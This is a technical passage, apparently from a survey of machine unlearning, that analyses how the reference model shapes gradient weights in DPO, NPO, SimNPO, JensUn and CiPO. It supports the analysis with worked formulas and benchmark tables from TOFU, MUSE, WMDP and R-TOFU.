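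### The weight on a pair of answers

Let the margin m be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one. The current model has margin m_θ and the reference model has margin m_ref. The difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss equals m_θ − m_ref, so the gradient on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,w\,\nabla_\theta m_\theta,\qquad w=\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

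Both answers in a pair have the same weight w. When the reference is a copy of the initial model, w starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls as the margin grows. If the preferred answer stays at its reference probability, w is half of NPO's weight W.

A model ranks a pair correctly when its margin is positive, but the weight w depends only on how far the margin has moved from the reference margin, m_ref. Suppose β = 1 and m_ref = −3. When the current margin reaches −1, the weight has dropped to 0.12, yet the worse answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the better one. Without m_ref in the formula, the weight would be 0.73. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction.

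The name is slightly misleading, because a frozen copy of the initial model does not single out wrongly ranked pairs for weaker updates. Every pair follows the same schedule, but the wrongly ranked ones need to change more. Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues found negative margins on about 45% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of chatbot replies, even under a reference model that had already been through preference tuning.

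### Why unlearning with refusals is the hard case

In unlearning, nearly every pair starts with a negative margin. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* describes the usual setup, in which the true answer is dispreferred, a refusal is preferred, and the reference is the model before unlearning. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) lists typical refusals for TOFU, such as "I'm not well-versed in that subject." The initial model has memorised the true answer, so it usually assigns that answer a higher probability than the refusal.

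If a model gives each token of a 20-token true answer a probability of 0.99, the answer's log-probability is about −0.2. A five-token refusal with a probability of 0.02 per token has a log-probability of about −19.6, so the margin between the refusal and the true answer is about −19.4. A false but fluent substitute may share much of its wording with the true answer, which would bring the margin closer to zero, but it stays negative as long as the model knows the fact.

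With a reference margin of −20, the true answer starts out about 490 million times as likely as the refusal. At β = 0.5, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067 by the time the margin reaches −10, and the true answer is still about 22,000 times as likely. Other values of β give very different results:

| β | Weight at margin −10 | Weight at margin 0 | Margin where the weight reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
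| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 | +440 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | +26 |
| 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 | −10.8 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | −15.4 |

At β = 0.1, updates are still fairly strong when the two answers become equally likely, but with longer refusals they are much weaker at that point. A refusal of fifteen tokens, each with probability 0.02, would put the starting margin near −60, and the update weight at margin 0 would then be only 0.0025.

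Lowering β has a cost of its own in DPO, because β also multiplies the whole gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models training as stalling once βw falls below some noise level τ, which happens after the margin has grown by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big).$$

With τ = 0.005, the margin grows by 9 at β = 0.5, by 29 at β = 0.1 and by 55 at β = 0.02, but at β = 0.01 training never starts. NPO avoids this problem because the factor 2/β in its loss cancels the β in the gradient. AdamW should also reduce the problem in practice, since it largely cancels a constant change in the gradient's scale.

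### The same margin can hide opposite outcomes

A margin of −10 does not show whether the model has forgotten anything. It can rise from −20 to −10 because the refusal became more likely, because the true answer became less likely, or both. At β = 0.5, DPO gives all these cases the same weight:

| What changed | Probability of true answer | Probability of refusal | DPO weight w | NPO weight W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
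| Nothing yet | About 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only the refusal | About 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0067 | 1 |
| Only the true answer | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0067 | 0.013 |
| Both equally | 0.007 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0067 | 0.15 |

If only the refusal changes, DPO nearly stops before it has removed anything. This is a risk early in training because the gradient of a token's log-probability contains the factor 1 − p. The factor is 0.98 for a refusal token with probability 0.02 and 0.01 for a memorised token with probability 0.99, so the first updates act mainly on the refusal. Raising the refusal's five tokens to about 0.14 each is enough to bring the margin to −10. The true answer's first token could still have a probability of 0.86, and the model would go on answering.

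If training only makes the true answer less likely, the model stops giving it but does not learn to refuse. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same effect in ordinary preference tuning, where strongly suppressing the dispreferred answer halts learning on both answers. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, notes that a model may stop producing the original answer and invent others. This is a failure if the developer wants a refusal, but it is close to success on TOFU, because the retrained model also makes up answers.

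NPO drops the preferred answer, so its weight does not depend on the refusal's probability, and a rise in that probability cannot end forgetting early. Dropping the preferred answer also avoids the needless refusals that Zhang and colleagues saw on commonsense questions.

### When DPO and reinforcement learning part ways

DPO's authors derived it from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure with a separate reward model and a KL penalty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two are equivalent only under a condition on the reference model. For a pair with rewards r_w and r_l, the best margin under the RLHF objective is

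$$m^{*}=m_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r_w-r_l}{\beta}.$$

If the reference margin is negative enough, m* is negative too, and the RLHF optimum itself ranks the pair wrongly. The claimed equivalence requires m* to be positive on every pair. It also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid of their reward difference.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term added only 0.20 to the margin on average, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of about 47.

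Their proposition on vanishing gradients concerns margins between m_ref and zero, where the model has improved on the reference but still ranks the pair wrongly. This region exists if the condition fails, and inside it DPO's weight is below 0.5 and shrinks as the margin approaches zero. The proof follows directly from the formula for w. It shows that progress slows but not that training gets stuck, because the gradient still points in the right direction and the weight at margin zero is σ(βm_ref), which is 0.12 for a reference margin of −20 and β = 0.1.

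The claim that DPO and RLHF diverge exactly where the condition fails has weaker support. The proof shows that raising the margin on a pair that violates the condition lowers the DPO loss. But if a pair always gets the same label, raising the margin lowers the loss even when the pair meets the condition. If the labels vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, DPO's optimum is m* whether or not the pair meets the condition. The divergence therefore depends on fixed labels at least as much as on the reference model.

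In unlearning, the true answer is labelled as dispreferred every time, so DPO has no finite optimum, while RLHF does. With a reward difference of 1, β = 0.5 and a reference margin of −20, RLHF would settle at a margin of −18, where the true answer is still some 66 million times as likely as the refusal. DPO's gradient weight at that margin is 0.27, so its training would continue. Premature satisfaction is therefore a milder limit than the KL penalty from which DPO derives.

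Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tested worse references by first fine-tuning the model on dispreferred replies. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies with those of a GPT-4 version. DPO scored between 15.5% and 17.2%, while their own method, which adds an extra margin to the DPO loss, scored between 24.3% and 27.6%. The fine-tuned model served as both reference and starting point, so the experiment cannot show which role hurt DPO.

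### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues propose a one-line fix called HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), which replaces m_ref in the loss with max(0, m_ref). The reference then has its usual effect on pairs it ranks correctly and none on the others. In the refusal example with β = 0.5, this raises the weight at margin −10 from 0.0067 to 0.993. The weight falls to 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely, and to 0.01 only when the refusal is almost 10,000 times as likely as the true answer.

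HyPO's headline gain over DPO is 41.2% on average, relative to DPO's scores, but those runs also used a better reference model and an additional fixed margin. A separate comparison isolates the clipping. DPO and the clipped version started from the same Llama-3-8B model and used identical settings. The table also shows a variant of DPO, started from the same model, that adds extra training on preferred replies:

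| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with extra training on preferred replies | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| DPO with clipped reference margin | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

Clipping clearly helped here, but probably not by restoring vanished updates. With the β of 0.01 used in these runs, a pair with a reference margin of −50 would still have a DPO weight of 0.38 at margin zero, compared with 0.5 after clipping. At the start of training, clipping would raise that pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.62. Clipping mainly shifted training toward wrongly ranked pairs, so the result is more relevant to the complaint about wrong examples than to the one about stopping too early.

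With all its additions, HyPO scored lower than DPO on grade-school mathematics from this starting model (49.7 against 54.7), though its average over six general tests was slightly higher. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a clipped reference, which scored 23.9% against 34.0% for their own method. This result does not contradict the gain over DPO, because the same judge scored DPO only on the deliberately damaged models, not on the ordinary one.

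In unlearning with refusals, HyPO's clipping would remove the reference from almost every pair. HyPO is meant to keep the reference where it ranks the two answers correctly, but a reference model that has memorised the forget set almost never ranks the refusal above the memorised answer.

### Why keep a reference at all?

Evidence for the reference's benefits goes back to Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They varied β when tuning a Mistral 7B model and measured, on held-out pairs, how often the model had improved on the reference margin and how often it ranked the pair correctly:

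| β | Improved on the reference | Ranked correctly | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

The gap at β = 0.1 fits premature satisfaction, since the model had improved on the reference for 72% of pairs but ranked only half of them correctly. A smaller β closed much of the gap, which suggests that the reference had limited how many pairs the model could rank correctly. But ranking accuracy is a poor proxy for output quality, since at β = 0.005 the model ranked the most pairs correctly and wrote worse replies. A second model, Tulu 2 7B, degenerated at that setting.

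Liu and colleagues also removed the reference from the DPO loss without adding any other safeguard. The best such run scored 12.84, and its replies were about twice as long as DPO's. Its ranking accuracy was 69.7%, well above the best DPO run's 60.5%. The reference seems to have stabilised the point at which the model ended its replies, but it did not prevent extreme changes to individual tokens.

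A stronger reference helped only if it resembled the model being trained. Using a later Mistral 7B model as the reference raised the Mistral score to 20.25, while using the far larger Llama-3-70B gave 15.37. For Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, the Llama reference raised the score slightly, and the Mistral reference lowered it below that of the initial model.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, attribute the benefit of a better reference to how it weights the training data. When the reference is a copy of the initial model, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the weights don't indicate which pairs to learn from first. Pre-DPO runs preference tuning once, then trains the initial model again with the tuned model as the reference. Pairs whose margins rose in the first run now start with larger weights. At β = 0.1, a pair whose margin rose from −20 to +10 in the first run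 starts the second with a weight of 0.95, while one that rose from −20 to only −18 starts at 0.55.

Pre-DPO improved the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points on average across four models. Longer training does not explain the gain. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DPO scored 36.3% after one epoch and 35.2% after two, while Pre-DPO scored 39.3% with the same total training as the two-epoch run. The reference helped less when Pan and colleagues had trained it on different pairs. They split a dataset in half and, for each half, used a reference trained on the other. This beat ordinary DPO on one half (12.9% against 11.6%) but not on the other (13.8% against 13.9%).

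Combining several references has been less successful. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model with seven references of up to 14 billion parameters. For six of the seven, DPO with that reference alone beat every combination on one dataset and all but one combination on the other. They conclude that the reference mainly keeps the output coherent and that it matters little which model is used. This conflicts with the Mistral and Tulu results, but they measured only how well the model ranked pairs, and Liu and colleagues had already shown that ranking and the quality of replies can move in opposite directions.

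### What carries over to NPO

Like DPO, NPO depends on change relative to the reference model. DPO compares two answers, so a margin of zero between them marks the point where the rejected answer has become unlikely enough, and HyPO's clipping relies on that point. NPO has no second answer to compare against, so it lacks this marker.

A similar fix for NPO would need a target probability. One could cap the reference probability at, say, 0.15 per token, roughly the retrained model's average on TOFU's forget answers. For a memorised 20-token answer and β = 0.1, W would then start at 1.96 and fall to 1 only when the answer's probability reached the target. Outside a benchmark, however, nobody has a retrained model to take this number from.

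The best values of β for preference tuning do not carry over to unlearning either. DPO worked best at 0.01 or 0.02 in the 2024 experiments, but those replies were hundreds of tokens long, and log-ratios add up over tokens. On TOFU's much shorter answers, β = 0.01 would make NPO behave almost like GA.

The stabilising benefit probably carries over to unlearning, since GA collapses where NPO does not. But while a more capable reference can help in chatbot tuning, it is not necessarily better for unlearning, because it may also contain the knowledge to be removed.

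Pre-DPO's way of choosing examples could even be harmful in unlearning. With an already unlearned model as the reference and β = 0.1, an answer whose log-probability fell by 40 in the first run would start the second with W = 1.96, while an answer that the first run failed to change would start at 1. Favouring pairs that are easy to learn is acceptable when training a chatbot, but in unlearning, the answers that have not changed still need work. This reference would give them about half the weight of answers that the first run had already shown to be easy to forget.

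## What happens when the reference is removed?

Removing the reference model from NPO turns it back into gradient ascent, unless something else makes the updates shrink during training. SimNPO compares each answer's probability with a fixed constant instead of the reference model's probability, and divides the log-probability by the answer's length. It beat NPO in most of the experiments by Fan and colleagues. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from dropping the reference, because the constant and the reference model's probability are almost equal for well-memorised answers.

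### Deleting the reference gives back GA

In terms of the two probabilities, NPO's gradient weight is

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

The simplest way to delete the reference is to set π_ref to zero. The rest of the fraction then cancels, so W equals 2 for every answer at every step. (Fan and colleagues give the weight as 1, but a constant factor changes only the step size.) Since W no longer depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, the updates never fade, and nothing prevents the collapse seen under GA.

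NPO's updates fade because the denominator of their weight contains a term that stays fixed while π_θ shrinks. That term does not have to come from a model, since with 1 in place of π_ref the weight still falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. But the probability of a whole answer depends heavily on its length. At β = 0.1, a 500-token passage with a probability of 0.5 per token would start with a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so training would never begin. A fixed constant therefore needs some correction for length.

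### SimNPO's loss and weight

SimNPO takes both changes from SimPO (simple preference optimization), a version of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. Let L be the answer's length in tokens and p̄ = π_θ(y|x)^{1/L} the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The loss on one example is

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{L}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\Big)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\gamma}\,\bar p^{\,\beta}\big).$$

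The margin γ is zero by default. With γ = 0, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac{V}{L}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad V=\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}.$$

V has the same form as NPO's W, with p̄ in place of the ratio r. This amounts to comparing the current model with an imaginary one that gives every token a probability of 1. The loss still cannot fall below zero, and the updates still gradually shrink.

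Removing the reference changes where they fade. V reaches 0.01 when p̄ = 199^{−1/β}, which is 0.12 at β = 2.5. This point is the same for any answer length or starting probability, whereas under NPO it depends on both. For the 5% TOFU task, Fan and colleagues searched values of β from 1.5 to 3.5, which put the point between 0.03 and 0.22 per token. The retrained model's average of 0.15 lies inside that range.

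The constant slows training about as well as the reference did. On the 5% task, the KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly logarithmically and at similar rates under NPO and SimNPO, but far faster under GA. As β approaches zero, V approaches 1 and SimNPO becomes GA with each answer's gradient divided by its length.

### A short answer and a long one

Take two memorised answers of 20 and 60 tokens, each with an initial probability of 0.99 per token. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is L times the gradient of its average log-probability per token, so the factor on the average is WL under NPO and V under SimNPO. With β = 0.1 for NPO and 2.5 for SimNPO, the factors are:

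| Probability per token | NPO, 20 tokens | NPO, 60 tokens | SimNPO, either length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (start) | 20 | 60 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 13 | 13 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.0015 | 0.017 |

NPO initially pushes the long answer three times as hard as the short one. The two pushes are equal at 0.70 per token, and by 0.15 the push on the long answer has almost vanished while the short answer still gets some. SimNPO gives both answers the same factor throughout. Fan and colleagues describe this as spending less effort on long answers, which is true per token, but a long answer also has more tokens.

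The reference has little effect in this example because its probability of 0.99 per token is so close to SimNPO's constant of 1. NPO would fade in almost the same way if β were 2.5 divided by the answer's length. For memorised answers, SimNPO is essentially NPO with a correction for length.

The constant matters for answers the model never learned. If such an answer starts with a probability of 0.15 per token, NPO gives it a weight of 1, while SimNPO's V starts at 0.017. GA's factor 1 − p is 0.85 for this answer and 0.01 for the memorised one. With that factor included, and if both answers have the same length, NPO's first update is 85 times as strong per token on the answer the model never learned as on the memorised one. Under SimNPO it is only about 1.5 times as strong, so SimNPO largely corrects GA's imbalance, which NPO initially leaves unchanged.

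A fixed constant has a drawback on ordinary text. At β = 2.5, a passage with an average probability of 0.1 per token would start with V = 0.006, even if it contained facts the model knows. This may be why the search on MUSE used smaller β values, from 0.5 to 1.

### What the margin does

In SimPO, γ sets the margin by which the preferred answer must outscore the dispreferred one. SimNPO has no preferred answer, so γ only delays the fading of V. The term e^γ p̄^β equals (p̄/c)^β, where c = e^{−γ/β}, so a positive γ lowers the constant that divides p̄ from 1 to c. At β = 2.5 and γ = 2, c is 0.45, and V reaches 0.01 when the per-token probability p̄ is 0.054 instead of 0.12.

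When Fan and colleagues varied β and γ on the 5% TOFU task, a larger γ lowered utility at every β, and forget quality fell towards zero if γ was too large or β too small. The best balance between utility and forget quality came at γ = 0. The drop in forget quality probably reflects over-forgetting, since these settings prolong the updates. This is a reason for caution about capping NPO's reference at a target probability, because such a cap works like a large γ and the updates continue even when the probability is well below the target.

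### SimNPO against NPO on TOFU

The main TOFU results for Llama-2-7B average five trials:

| Task | Method | Forget quality | Utility | Word overlap, retained authors | Probability, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Initial model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5% | NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 5% | SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 10% | NPO | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
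| 10% | SimNPO | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

On the 5% task, SimNPO's gain in forget quality is small, even though the p-value rises from 0.79 to 0.99. With 200 questions, these p-values correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.065 and 0.045 between the two cumulative distributions, a difference of about four questions. Both p-values are far above the usual threshold of 0.05. SimNPO's advantage is clearer on the 10% task, mainly in utility.

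That utility score, 0.63, is slightly above the initial model's, but SimNPO still did some harm. Word overlap on retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.54. The drop doesn't show in the harmonic mean because scores on real authors and world facts rose.

On the forget set, the columns labelled as one minus the word overlap and one minus the probability hold raw scores for the unlearned models. For word overlap, the label would otherwise mean that a model trained to answer "I don't know" reproduced 98% of the right answers. The corrected values are:

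| 5% task, forget set | Word overlap | Probability | Mean truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Retrained model | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

On this reading, both methods made the answers less likely than retraining would, and SimNPO lowered their likelihood slightly more. SimNPO came slightly closer to the retrained model in word overlap, but its main advantage was in the relative likelihood it assigned to right and wrong answers, which forget quality measures.

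The NPO and SimNPO runs differed in more than the loss. On the 5% task, NPO trained for up to 20 epochs and SimNPO for 10, and the searches for a weight to balance forgetting against retention covered 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO and 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO. When Fan and colleagues later fine-tuned the unlearned models on part of the forget set, the SimNPO models recovered the forgotten answers more slowly than the NPO models.

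### Longer texts

On MUSE News, SimNPO brought the model closer to the retrained one on every score except VerbMem, where both methods had already overshot:

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem, forget set | PrivLeak | KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 20.75 | 33.32 | 0.00 | 53.79 |
| NPO | 2.53 | 56.93 | 108.91 | 37.58 |
| SimNPO | 2.34 | 44.84 | 72.93 | 39.65 |

SimNPO lowered the score on forget-set questions by 18 points, compared with 6 for NPO. It also damaged the retain set slightly less, so more aggressive training alone doesn't explain the larger drop. Its PrivLeak of 72.93 still indicates heavy over-forgetting of the passages. (Fan and colleagues give 11.90 in their text, which conflicts with their table.) On the Harry Potter books, SimNPO kept a retain-set score of 48.27, compared with 23.71 for NPO, but it reduced the forget-set score to zero, well below the retrained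 model's 28.90.

The largest difference appears in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, who used no retain data in these runs:

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Harry Potter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 63.70 | 58.10 | 39.99 | 60.45 |
| NPO | 62.69 | 56.88 | 25.21 | 54.79 |
| SimNPO | 27.10 | 47.37 | 6.87 | 51.84 |

SimNPO fell almost to the guessing level on biology, where NPO had barely moved, but it lost 10.7 points on general knowledge. The formulas predict this for long passages. Small drops in each token's probability add up over 512 tokens and are enough to end NPO's updates, while SimNPO's updates continue because they depend on the per-token average. The gap was small on the cybersecurity questions, where SimNPO scored 34.22 and NPO scored 36.89.

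Fan and colleagues got a very different result for NPO on the same biology questions with the same model, Zephyr-7B. NPO and SimNPO both cut accuracy from 65% to 26%, and SimNPO's only advantage was a smaller drop in MMLU score, from 0.59 to 0.48 rather than 0.44. Fan and colleagues used learning rates no higher than Yang and colleagues' 5 × 10⁻⁶, but they updated the whole model instead of selected layers, used a retain loss, and searched β from 0.05 to 7.5. A frozen reference can therefore prevent forgetting on this task under some settings but not others.

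### Is it the reference or the length?

SimNPO removes the reference model and adds length normalization at the same time, so comparing it with NPO can't show how much each change contributes. The missing experiment would keep NPO's reference model and divide its log-ratio by response length.

Fan and colleagues tested length alone in a different way. They set β to zero, which removes the fading weight, and compared GA with and without division by length, both with a retain loss. Dividing by length clearly improved forget quality on the 5% TOFU task, and they conclude that it helps explain SimNPO's lead over NPO. That conclusion is reasonable, but dividing by length also shrinks the whole forget gradient relative to the retain gradient, which could have helped GA even if every answer had the same length.

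Their experiments with GPT-2 and ten-state Markov chains come closer to separating the two effects. Retained sequences favour states 1 to 3, and the two groups to be forgotten favour 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. A sequence in its favoured states has a 20% chance of leaving them at each step, and once it has left, the next state is random. They measured forgetting by how far the model's predictions had moved from the true transition probabilities.

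In the experiment on length, one forget group had 20-step sequences and the other had 5-step sequences. Once NPO had forgotten the short sequences as thoroughly as a retrained model, it predicted retained sequences worse than SimNPO did at the same level of forgetting. The initial model, which served as the reference, had learned both groups equally well, so it gave every step about the same probability. NPO's disadvantage here must therefore come mostly from length.

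In one version of the experiment, the model had never seen one of the two forget groups. All sequences were 20 steps long, so length could not favour either group. NPO started with a weight of 1 on both groups. At SimNPO's setting of β = 4, V starts at about 0.0008 for a typical sequence in the learned group and 0.0002 for one in the unseen group. This difference fits SimNPO's better results here, which are some evidence for removing the reference. The TOFU run with a half-memorised forget set supports the same conclusion, because both halves contained the same kind of answers.

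An ablation by Yang and colleagues also holds granularity fixed while changing the reference. Their method, CALIBURN, weights each token separately and replaces the token's reference probability with one minus the current model's own probability. Trained on short question-answer pairs, it lowered the Harry Potter score from 39.99 to 0.74. Restoring a frozen reference raised the score to 21.16, and returning to whole answers raised it to 35.04. MMLU stayed between 59.10 and 60.29 in all three runs, so general damage to the model does not explain the differences in forgetting. Both changes mattered, but CALIBURN's replacement for the reference adapts during training, unlike SimNPO's.

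The gains therefore probably have different sources on different tasks. On standard TOFU, the initial model has memorised nearly every answer, so the reference is close to SimNPO's constant and most of the gain should come from the length correction. Removing the reference matters when the forget set mixes memorised and unmemorised material, and this addresses the complaint about wrong examples. The length correction addresses the complaint about stopping too early, which applies most to long passages.

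### Does SimNPO drift too far from the initial model?

*Unlearning That Lasts* argues that SimNPO often drifts from the initial model because it has no term to control this, and that the drift causes a large loss of utility even with a retain loss. The study introduces JensUn and tests it against other methods on 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. The answers are names, places or dates. A model counts as remembering a fact if it correctly answers any of 15 paraphrases of the question, with or without example questions in the prompt. To measure utility, a judge model compares the unlearned model's replies to everyday requests with the initial model's, and a win rate of 0.5 means equal quality.

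| Method | Forgotten facts still known | Retained facts known | MMLU | Variety of wording | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
| GA + retain loss | 2.0% | 46.8% | 57.5 | 442 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 57.6 | 447 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32.0% | 50.4% | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |

With SimNPO, the model forgot less than with NPO and wrote far worse replies. MMLU does not show this, because a model can pick the right option without being able to write a sentence. The win rate was just as low on two other models, 0.06 on Phi-3 Mini and 0.05 on Llama-3.1-8B.

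The formula plausibly explains the weak forgetting. The initial model gave these answers an average log-probability of −1.78 per token, or a probability of about 0.17. At β = 2.5, SimNPO would therefore start with V = 0.02, as if the model had already forgotten most of them. The answers are obscure facts that the model can often recall, but without much confidence, so SimNPO's constant of 1 is a poor starting point. NPO has an advantage here because its frozen reference uses each answer's own starting probability.

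The poor replies are harder to blame on the missing reference, since NPO has a reference and still scored only 0.27. The retain loss is a more likely cause, because it trained the model on hundreds of answers only a few words long. When asked for a snarky one-sentence summary of *The Shining*, NPO's model replied with just the title. In a sweep over the retain weight, one run of GA with a heavily weighted retain loss retained 67% of the facts it was supposed to forget, so forgetting is unlikely to explain its low win rate of 0.18. In the main runs, SimNPO's retain loss had eight times the weight of its forget loss, while NPO's two losses had equal weights.

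SimNPO also kept its utility on the study's other benchmark, RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), where Phi-3 Mini was trained to forget ten famous people. The forget and retain data were both longer texts, and the forget loss had eight times the weight of the retain loss. SimNPO's win rate was 0.47 and NPO's was 0.48. When asked directly, the original model gave 78.6% of the facts, compared with 42.7% after SimNPO and 50.4% after NPO. The objection therefore holds for the short factual answers but not for SimNPO in general.

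### JensUn uses the initial model only for retention

JensUn drops the initial model from the forget loss and trains the current model to answer forget questions with a fixed string, "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the true answer. The initial model still appears in the retain loss, which, much like the retain KL, penalises the current model when its output distribution on retain questions departs from the initial model's.

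Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Unlike KL divergence, it can never exceed log 2. Its gradient is also small when the model is still far from the target. If the model gives the target token a probability q, the total size of the gradient on the token scores is

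$$2(1-q)\ \text{for KL},\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}\ \text{for JSD}.$$

When the model gives a refusal token probability q = 0.001, the L1 norm of the logit gradient is 2.0 for a KL forget loss and 0.007 for JensUn's Jensen-Shannon loss. At q = 0.1, the norms are 1.8 and 0.22. The retain gradient is zero at the first step because the current and initial models are identical. A KL forget loss therefore makes its largest changes before the retain term can counteract them, as NPO does while W is near 1. JensUn's forget gradient starts small and grows only once the refusal has become more likely.

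*Unlearning That Lasts* tested a version with KL divergence in both losses. It forgot almost as much as JensUn, leaving 1% of the facts, but its win rate was 0.36 against JensUn's 0.48. Keeping the initial model in the retain loss was therefore not enough to protect the replies, and the choice of divergence also mattered. JensUn's result also shows that a model can forget thoroughly with little damage without a reference in the forget loss, at least when the goal is a refusal. The refusals spread slightly to neighbouring topics, where 4.2% of answers to retain questions were refusals or repeated fragments of one. This rose to 9.0% on topics close to the Cod Wars.

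### Reasoning traces without a reference

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and facts they were trained to forget can remain there even when the final answer omits them. Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, propose an unlearning method for such models that uses a pairwise loss without a reference model. They argue that a reference model may still encode the association to be forgotten, so the updates should not depend on that model.

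The method first asks the initial model to invent a false but plausible answer to each forget question, and then a chain of thought that leads to it. A few epochs of ordinary fine-tuning teach the model these invented responses. In every later epoch, the current model answers the forget questions again, and its own output becomes the dispreferred response, with the invented one as the preferred response. Training then minimises

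$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{L_c}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{L_d}\log\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x)-\gamma\Big),$$

where y_c is the invented response, y_d is the model's current one, and L_c and L_d are their lengths. Two further terms reward the invented responses directly and preserve the retain set.

The argument against the reference is stronger here than for NPO, because a pairwise loss with a reference can have the same problem as DPO, where the gradient shrinks before the model favors the preferred response. In this reference-free loss, the gradient weight stays at one half or more until the invented response is the more likely of the two per token. Averaging over tokens also matters, because reasoning traces are hundreds of tokens long and summed log-ratios would become very large.

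Li and colleagues tested the method on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Results for the 1% task, with GSM8K as a test of grade-school mathematics:

| Model | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | Utility | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| CiPO | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

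NPO destroyed the model's ability to solve mathematics problems, while CiPO kept most of it. On questions about real public figures, CiPO cut accuracy on the forget set from 80% to 32%, and accuracy on the retain set rose slightly, from 79% to 81%. NPO cut accuracy to 37% on the forget set and 23% on the retain set. CiPO's forgetting was still far from complete, since a judge model rated the leakage in the model's reasoning at 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.79.

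The experiments do not show that removing the reference caused these gains. Li and colleagues removed the warm-up, the pairwise loss, the direct reward for invented responses and the fresh sampling in turn, and each removal made the method worse. They did not test DPO in place of the pairwise loss, which would have added the reference while keeping everything else the same. NPO also trained without invented responses, and that difference alone could explain much of the gap.

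## Can the reference be loosened or updated during training?

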